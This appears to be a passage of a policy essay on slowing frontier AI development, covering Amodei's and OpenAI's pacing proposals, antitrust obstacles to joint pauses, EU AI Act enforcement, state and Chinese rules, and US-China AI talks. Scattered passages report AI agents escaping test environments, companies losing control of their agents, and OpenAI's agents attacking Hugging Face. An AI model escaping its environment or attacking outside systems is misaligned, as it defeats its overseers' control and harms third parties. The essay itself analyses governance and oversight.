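Work on embedded evaluators went further than the rest of the plan. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An outside group was now reporting on the process that worries Amodei most. In late November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would do the same.

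### The proposals of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei asked for a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development more generally. The first three measures would let the government see what companies are doing, and the last two would limit how fast they develop AI.

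The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model that advances the frontier could be used in research on more capable models. A qualified agency could extend it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps each generation of AI from immediately speeding up the next and gives people time to study the new model first.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety and security work. It is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require, as one would expect in a collective action problem, since a law would hold Anthropic's rivals to the same wait.

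The company could continue its research with older models during the wait, so how much a wait slows research depends on how quickly new models arrive. Anthropic's two launches that autumn were 48 days apart. At that rate, a 14-day wait would end long before the next launch, but with a 60-day wait the company would launch a successor before it could use the previous model for capability research. This comparison is rough, because companies finish training models some time before they release them and not every release advances the frontier.

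Altman and Brockman published their statement later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits, adjusted over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which restricts how fast AI progresses, such a cap would restrict how capable it becomes. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers agree on a first limit, set by a measurement they can all track, and cross it only after reaching a specific safety milestone. His proposal would come closer to an enforceable rule than anything the executives said in September, provided that companies can measure progress in the same way.

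The two companies' leaders agree that any limits must also bind other developers, but they are less clear about who should impose them. OpenAI also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Amodei prefers regulation of all American frontier developers because it covers even those unwilling to cooperate.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Suppose OpenAI and Google agreed not to release new models for three months. They might do so for safety, but customers would get worse products than they would under competition, and neither company would have to fear losing business to the other. A cartel that agrees to produce less oil has much the same effect.

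Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning the companies can't defend them by arguing that they had a good reason. Felstead warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category.

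Courts may not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that such competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies might persuade a court that a catastrophe affecting people who never bought their products is different, but if they failed, they could have to pay triple damages.

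The legal risk varies greatly with how the firms cooperate. This table draws on analyses by Felstead and Holland & Knight and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| What companies do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical warnings about attacks, flaws or incidents | Low | A 2014 government statement treats similar sharing on cybersecurity as unlikely to be a problem |
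| Pause separately, each by its own decision | Low | There is no agreement |
| Fund safety research together but set their own timetables | Lower than for a joint slowdown | The agreement doesn't limit what they produce |
| Hire the same auditor under separate contracts, with failed tests triggering pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test can stop another company's work |
| Agree on a joint pause or slowdown | High | A court may see a limit on output |
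| Obey a law that requires all of them to stop | Very low | Following a legal order is not a conspiracy |

The row on the shared auditor comes from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses, other developers hear of it and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause credible, including firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A vague understanding is legally safer, but it gives each company much less reason to trust the others.

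Amodei therefore asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI disagreed. Altman wrote on 14 September that companies need not wait for an exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. The two views are legally compatible. Without a waiver, companies can probably discuss how to stop a model from breaking out of a test environment, but they could get into a lot of legal trouble for discussing when to train the next one.

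The government showed little interest in granting the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, was more welcoming and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run antitrust enforcement there, argued that no exemption is necessary because the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

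In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the rollout of AI needs special protection from antitrust law. The most common answer in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public. The Chamber chose the experts and quoted them anonymously, so their answers are only a sample of informed opinion.

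Guidance tells companies what the agencies will do, but it does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after the essay. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop the agreement.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their case would be stronger if the companies had slowed down together afterwards, but Google's releases continued,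 and Anthropic and OpenAI describe their delays as their own decisions, which is roughly what a lawyer would have advised.

A statute would solve most of the antitrust problem. Felstead argues that if Congress required every frontier developer to wait, the companies would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Antitrust law makes voluntary coordination harder but does not block a binding rule, so American companies that want a joint slowdown have good reason to ask for regulation even if they trust one another completely.

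### The charge that pacing protects the leaders

Critics question the motives behind the request. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle", because only large, established developers can afford to comply. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who would control it. Gomez of Cohere called the plan the latest effort by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape regulation.

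Part of the suspicion comes from Amodei's own argument that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. A rule that solves a collective action problem provides this benefit, but so does a cartel. To tell which one this is, one has to look at what the rule would require and who would control it.

The plan's audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators cost money whatever a company's size, so they weigh more heavily on a new frontier developer than on an established one. The plan's other main part, the waiting period, has the opposite effect if it covers only models that advance the frontier, because it holds back the leader while those behind catch up. Amodei's proposals are for frontier developers, so most startups would not have to comply, because they build products on other companies' models. A startup that wanted to train a frontier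 model would have to comply, but it would already need an enormous amount of money for computing.

Amodei also asks for things that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he opposes letting companies use compliance to shield themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both, but thinks even the standards of the "race to the top" are still woefully inadequate. Le Pogam's point about the regulator is harder to answer. An agency that can extend a waiting period can favor one company over another, and a fixed period in the statute would leave it less room to do so than case-by-case decisions.

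The evaluators' independence is also in question. The American Conservative reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its report on Anthropic's accelerating progress was unflattering. But a government that relied on evaluators to enforce a rule would want to appoint and pay them itself.

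The November essay drew particular scorn for its timing, as it appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose about 7% the morning the essay appeared. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* acknowledges that a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay. It also points out that only Anthropic's own documents record the original and new dates for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough.

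The prospectus is better evidence than the share price. On 26 October Anthropic told prospective investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A false statement in a prospectus could lead to legal penalties, so even the blog's author believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The theory about share sales also doesn't fit OpenAI well. Altman said that the company would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

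### What three months of conduct can show

Anthropic postponed its largest training run while Google was releasing one model after another, so competition leaves companies some choice. But a six-week delay is short enough to fit within the usual gap between American developers, and Anthropic's policy already promised to delay for safety when the company has a significant lead. It remains unclear what the company would do if a delay made it lose its position, because the postponed model would not have been ready for customers by now anyway.

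No one can separate the firms' voluntary restraint from the pressures of that autumn. The companies had just lost control of their own agents, Congress was considering bans, and an election was weeks away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the threat of binding rules produced some of the restraint, which might weaken if that threat recedes.

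The episode provides little evidence about whether companies can coordinate, because they never made an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down separately, at different times and for different reasons. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, at some levels of danger both firms want to slow down if each is sure the other will too, but American law discourages the promises that would give them that assurance. Google may have carried on because it preferred to race or because its lawyers told it not to match a competitor's pause, and the public record is consistent with both explanations.

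Amodei writes that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but also that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China without creating a serious danger to national security. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By these figures, unless export controls lengthen the lead, American companies slowing down together could gain at most about a year, even with a law behind them, and only by giving up the entire lead. That is the low end of what he hopes for and half of the high end. Any further time would have to come from an agreement that includes China.

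## What binding rules have changed so far

No global law binds AI companies, so the closest evidence comes from large jurisdictions that regulate companies based elsewhere. The best example is the European Union (EU) AI Act, which applies to American frontier developers whether or not the American government approves, much as an international rule would if other countries adopted it without the United States.

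### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for developers concern "general-purpose" models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. A company in San Francisco that offers such a model in the EU must comply and appoint an EU-based representative.

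These developers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build products on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though developers can contest the presumption for a particular model. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. They must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The risks include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

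These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion, or 11 days of revenue. If Meta saw a one-in-four chance of paying that much, the expected penalty would be $1.5 billion, and breaking the rule would still be profitable if it brought in more than that. The Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost more than the fine if the company depends on that one model.

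### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 full signatories, including the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as Microsoft and Amazon.

Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed reported that Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, criticizing the rest for "overreach", and that no Chinese company had signed. Companies that refuse the code must still comply with the law, so Meta has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

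Under the safety chapter, a company should decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, and should hold back or restrict the model if they are not. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The companies had promised something close to this in Seoul, and it has the same weakness, since a company under pressure from competitors can accept more risk.

### What companies did in the first year

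The Commission reports that it received information from developers and held regular "technical compliance dialogues" with them during the year before it could impose fines. This is probably progress, since there was little evidence that developers shared such information with the US government under the White House commitments. But the Commission is describing its own work, and outsiders can't see what changed as a result.

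Outsiders can check the summaries of training data because the law requires companies to publish them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from the major developers, although many of them had released updated models since the duty began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August the Commission's AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in its informal dialogues.

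For a year, companies largely ignored a legal duty that carried no immediate penalty, even though a summary costs far less than a delay in training. Some may have been waiting to see how strictly the Commission would interpret the rule, or worried about helping copyright holders sue them. On this point, the law had little more effect than a voluntary commitment would have.

The Act also did not stop companies from weakening their promises to pause. Anthropic dropped its promise six months after the EU duties began. xAI got an F in the AI Safety Index even though it had signed the safety chapter.

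Companies often warn that regulation will keep new models out of Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, checked this against 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta's rate in the EU was about 26%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any.

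The data end before the Commission could impose fines, so the Act may still cause delays. But a delay in Europe would do little to slow competition, because a company would keep training its next model and selling its current one elsewhere. Anthropic withheld the web version of Claude 3 Opus from the EU for 71 days, which made European users wait but gave competitors no assurance that Anthropic was being more careful.

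### Do European rules spread?

A rule that covers only Europe could still change how companies behave worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarizes the theory as saying that companies often adopt European rules even where those rules have no legal force, because they can't afford to lose the European market. Bradford adds that this works best when a company can't easily make a separate product for Europe.

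EU data protection law has changed how websites treat users in Europe, but it has had less effect elsewhere. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared 525 popular websites as seen from different countries. The sites connected users in Germany and Spain to 50.5% fewer trackers than users in countries outside the EU. About 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in every country, which suggests a moderate Brussels effect. Many others showed banners only in the EU, so the law protected Europeans without improving privacy elsewhere.

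The AI Act's safety duties might spread beyond Europe more easily than cookie banners. Training a second frontier model just for Europe would be extremely expensive, and a test for dangerous capabilities is equally useful wherever people use the model. A company that fixes a flaw to satisfy the AI Office will probably fix it for everyone. Labels and product features are easier to confine to one region. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies have responded to EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services.

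The main evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, 53% of those cited the Act in their disclosures, and 47% of the companies citing it had headquarters outside the EU. These figures imply that roughly 96 companies based outside the EU cited the Act, about 3% of the sample. Many of them probably sell in Europe and have to comply anyway. The analysis also relies on company disclosures, and a company can cite a law without changing how it trains or tests a model.

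Other signs of the AI Act's influence are weaker. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, 2026) found that about 1,500 of more than five million Hugging Face records, or 0.03%, mentioned the Act. Some of these stated only that the Act did not apply. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Mistral, a French company, was the only chatbot provider to cite the Act in its privacy documents. Neither study is a strong test of the Act's influence, since Hugging Face hosts many small models and the Act is not mainly a privacy law.

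No study has yet shown that a frontier developer changed its safety practices worldwide because of the Act. This would be hard to show because the leading developers had safety frameworks before the code existed.

### The first enforcement

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Besides the letters about training data, it asked the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office judged the documents insufficient.

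On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had broken out of test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission therefore can't rely on company reports alone to learn of every incident.

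On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers testing. But the Commission's guidance says that developers of the most advanced models must assess risks from development as well as use, and Bloomberg's sources say the escapes could count as a failure to do that. The Commission's case would probably be stronger if the company later sold the model in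 Europe than if it never released it. If the lawyers are right, Europe's main AI law does not cover the stage at which the most alarming incidents of 2026 took place.

The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

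The US government, by contrast, took days to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. A company's home government can use national security powers that a foreign regulator lacks. This is another reason an international rule would depend so heavily on Washington.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. China has regulated public AI services since 2023.

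| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | Developers of models presumed to carry systemic risk | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal from the market |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
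| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China, measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment, register, control content | Warnings, suspension of the service and penalties under other laws |

A fine of $1 million equals less than three minutes of Meta's revenue, so the California law relies mostly on publicity. It also makes a company's promises partly enforceable, because the company must follow the framework it publishes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model. A company can also rewrite its framework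 if it publishes the change and gives a reason. This allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, which it did a month after the law took effect.

Unlike the other three, SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This gives a regulator some view of the work that matters for recursive self-improvement, although the companies assess the risk themselves.

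China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Developers must test whether a chatbot refuses forbidden questions, and the official standard is a refusal rate of at least 95%. By March 2025 regulators had registered 346 services. Much of the testing concerns political content. The rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer can train a dangerous model without passing any of these tests.

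These rules only partly achieve the two easier degrees of restraint. The EU bans some harmful uses, such as AI that manipulates people, and since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It also requires testing and can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but developers do not need its approval to release one. None of the four laws limits how fast a company may develop AI or use it to improve later systems.

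### How competition weakens the rules

Two American state legislatures passed stronger rules. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which contained a similar prohibition, in 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and cut the fines. Both states ended up requiring developers to publish documents, but without the prohibition, which was the part most likely to delay a release.

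Competition between governments has affected the rules too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the US would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. Hajdari notes that in July 2026 the country still had no overarching federal AI law to replace the state laws.

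The EU amended its AI Act to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). About 40 large businesses had signed a "Stop the Clock" petition, and the US government had linked tariff relief to changes in European digital rules. The European Commission said consultations in 2025 had revealed problems in carrying out the law. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* concludes that public sources can't show how much of the delay came from outside pressure and how much from these practical problems.

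The duties for frontier developers, the part of the Act that matters most here, took effect on schedule despite lobbying. Enforcing them may be harder. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the earlier example with three companies, the country outside the rule only attracted business, but a powerful country can also punish governments that apply the rule to its companies.

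Companies have been less willing to leave the EU than they suggested. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might withdraw if it could not comply with the Act, but the company stayed and signed the code. Access to several hundred million customers seems to be worth the paperwork, though a rule that imposed long delays would give companies a stronger reason to leave.

### Do rules lose the race?

The usual argument against stricter rules is that a country that slows its own companies will hand the lead to a rival. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and tries to refute it by asking whether deregulation makes a country safer.

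Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, first argues that a lead in AI does not last, because other countries quickly learn to build what the leader has built. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that regulation need not slow innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Finally, he argues that deregulating out of fear of other countries makes every country less secure, because it spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and encourages developers to deploy systems they can't control.

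The argument about leads is only partly convincing. A small gap in test scores can represent months of work, and American developers were still some months ahead in late 2026. A few months could matter a lot if AI greatly speeds up its own development. But supporters of deregulation need the lead to be a lasting one, and it has not become that.

His argument about innovation is weaker. He cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness, but even a small loss of competitiveness matters. Under light rules, companies spend less on lawyers, new competitors can enter more easily, and people get useful products sooner. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists estimated in 2022 that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones arriving. Some of those apps may have survived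 only by misusing data, but others would have been useful. Delaying an AI tool that helps doctors or scientists also harms people.

How much this objection matters depends on the rule. The EU's duties for frontier developers fall on a few rich companies and had caused no clear delays by May 2026, so the economic case against them is fairly weak. It is stronger against a waiting period or a general slowdown, which would delay useful products along with dangerous ones. Abiri's claim that good regulation slows development only a little can't justify such a rule. Supporters of the rule have to show that avoiding the danger justifies delaying the benefits, and that a rival would not use the time to catch up.

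## What governments have agreed, and what experts and the public want

An agreement that included China would ease the worry that a rival will use a slowdown to catch up. Governments have negotiated about AI since 2023 and signed several texts, but almost nothing in them requires companies to change what they do.

### Summits, codes and a convention

| Agreement | Who joined | Who stayed out | Does it bind? | Does it touch companies? |
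|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 countries and the EU | China, which is not a G7 member | No | Yes, but they choose whether to follow it |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Most other countries had no invitation | No | Only by encouraging openness about risks |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement | China took part but did not sign | No | 16 companies made separate voluntary commitments |
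| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signatories include the US, Britain, Japan and the EU | China | Yes, for states that ratify it, once five have done so | Indirectly, as each state decides how to apply it to them |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and Britain | No | No |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | The dialogue is open to all UN members | The US later voted against appointing the panel | No | No |
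| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organizations, including the US and China | No leading AI power | No | Some companies made separate voluntary commitments |

The summit at Bletchley Park in England focused mainly on safety, and governments raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In Seoul, ministers agreed to work out shared thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Such thresholds could have been the basis for a common rule. The ministers wanted proposals in time for the Paris summit, but governments adopted no common thresholds there.

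By the time of the Paris summit, Donald Trump had returned to office and revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final statement, although most of it concerned access to AI, jobs and the environment. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance. A year later both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI and relies on voluntary cooperation.

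The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the agreements covered less on safety. This fits Barrett's theory that large agreements hold together when they achieve little, though the hosts' interests probably mattered too. France wanted investment, and India wanted developing countries to have a share in the technology.

Roussel and colleagues interpret governments' actions as showing a growing fear of losing control, but their account of the summits ends with Seoul and leaves out the later Paris summit, where the trend reversed.

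The G7 code lists 11 actions for developers, including testing models and reporting incidents. Since 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has published reports in which companies describe how they follow the code. Twenty organizations took part in the first round. The reports make it easier to compare companies, but each company writes its own.

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. It requires its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. Members don't have to apply it to national security, and it largely excludes research on unreleased systems. It would therefore do little about a company racing to build a more capable model in private, even in a country that had ratified it.

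The UN panel's 40 experts summarize the evidence on AI each year without prescribing policy. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A shared scientific account could help governments agree on where the danger begins, which mattered a great deal in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But the panel can't demand access to a company's models, and the United States, where the leading developers are based, opposes the panel.

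Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that President Xi Jinping promoted China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could set governance rules and might be based in Shanghai. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

### The United States and China in 2026

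The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They exchanged views on risks and governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to a report in 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* (Radio China). That November, the White House's account of a meeting between Biden and Xi recorded that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

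Talks resumed under Trump. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, consultant Paul Triolo said he expected the first talks to cover basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. The two countries need a shared definition to write a rule that covers the same companies in both.

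Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted an "incident line" between the governments. The next step would be shared protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for non-state actors with cyber or biological weapons, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

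The text that came out of the visit had less substance. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The governments established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost the same but calls the technology "super intelligence". The matching wording makes it harder for either government to deny what it agreed to, but neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or gives companies any duty. When Trump and Xi met again in November, officials still had to settle how the channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

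An incident channel could still be very useful. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the officials making the call would have to know about the escape, and European regulators learned of some of this year's incidents from the press. The channel would also not slow the race that made the accident more likely.

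In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

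The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. Its only sentence on AI reports that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account attributes nothing on AI to Trump. Bessent's description also changed during the interview, from "any military decisions" to launching a "major military operation". The second wording might let a drone choose its own target once a person had ordered the operation, which the first would rule out.

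Trump said the same day that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He also told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". A spoken understanding between two leaders can lead to a written one, and officials may prefer to work out the details in private. But until they publish the terms, outsiders cannot tell what either side has promised, and legislatures have no text to turn into law.

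### Why both governments resist a slowdown

Trump's main objection is that the United States is ahead. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). After Xi's visit, he said the United States led by a year or more and refused to share the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

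If his estimate of the lead is right, the United States has more room for caution than Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months implies. A slowdown of a few months would leave American companies in front even if China did not slow down. But Trump also wants to preserve the size of the lead, which any one-sided delay would reduce. His refusal to open up would also make a mutual slowdown harder to verify.

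Bessent argues more specifically that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that American laboratories can best protect the country by staying at the frontier. He is partly right. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it after its developer agrees to stop, so defenders will need good tools even under a treaty. However, Frudd reports that he also claimed that "any" AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That is wrong, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the summer, a danger that came from American progress.

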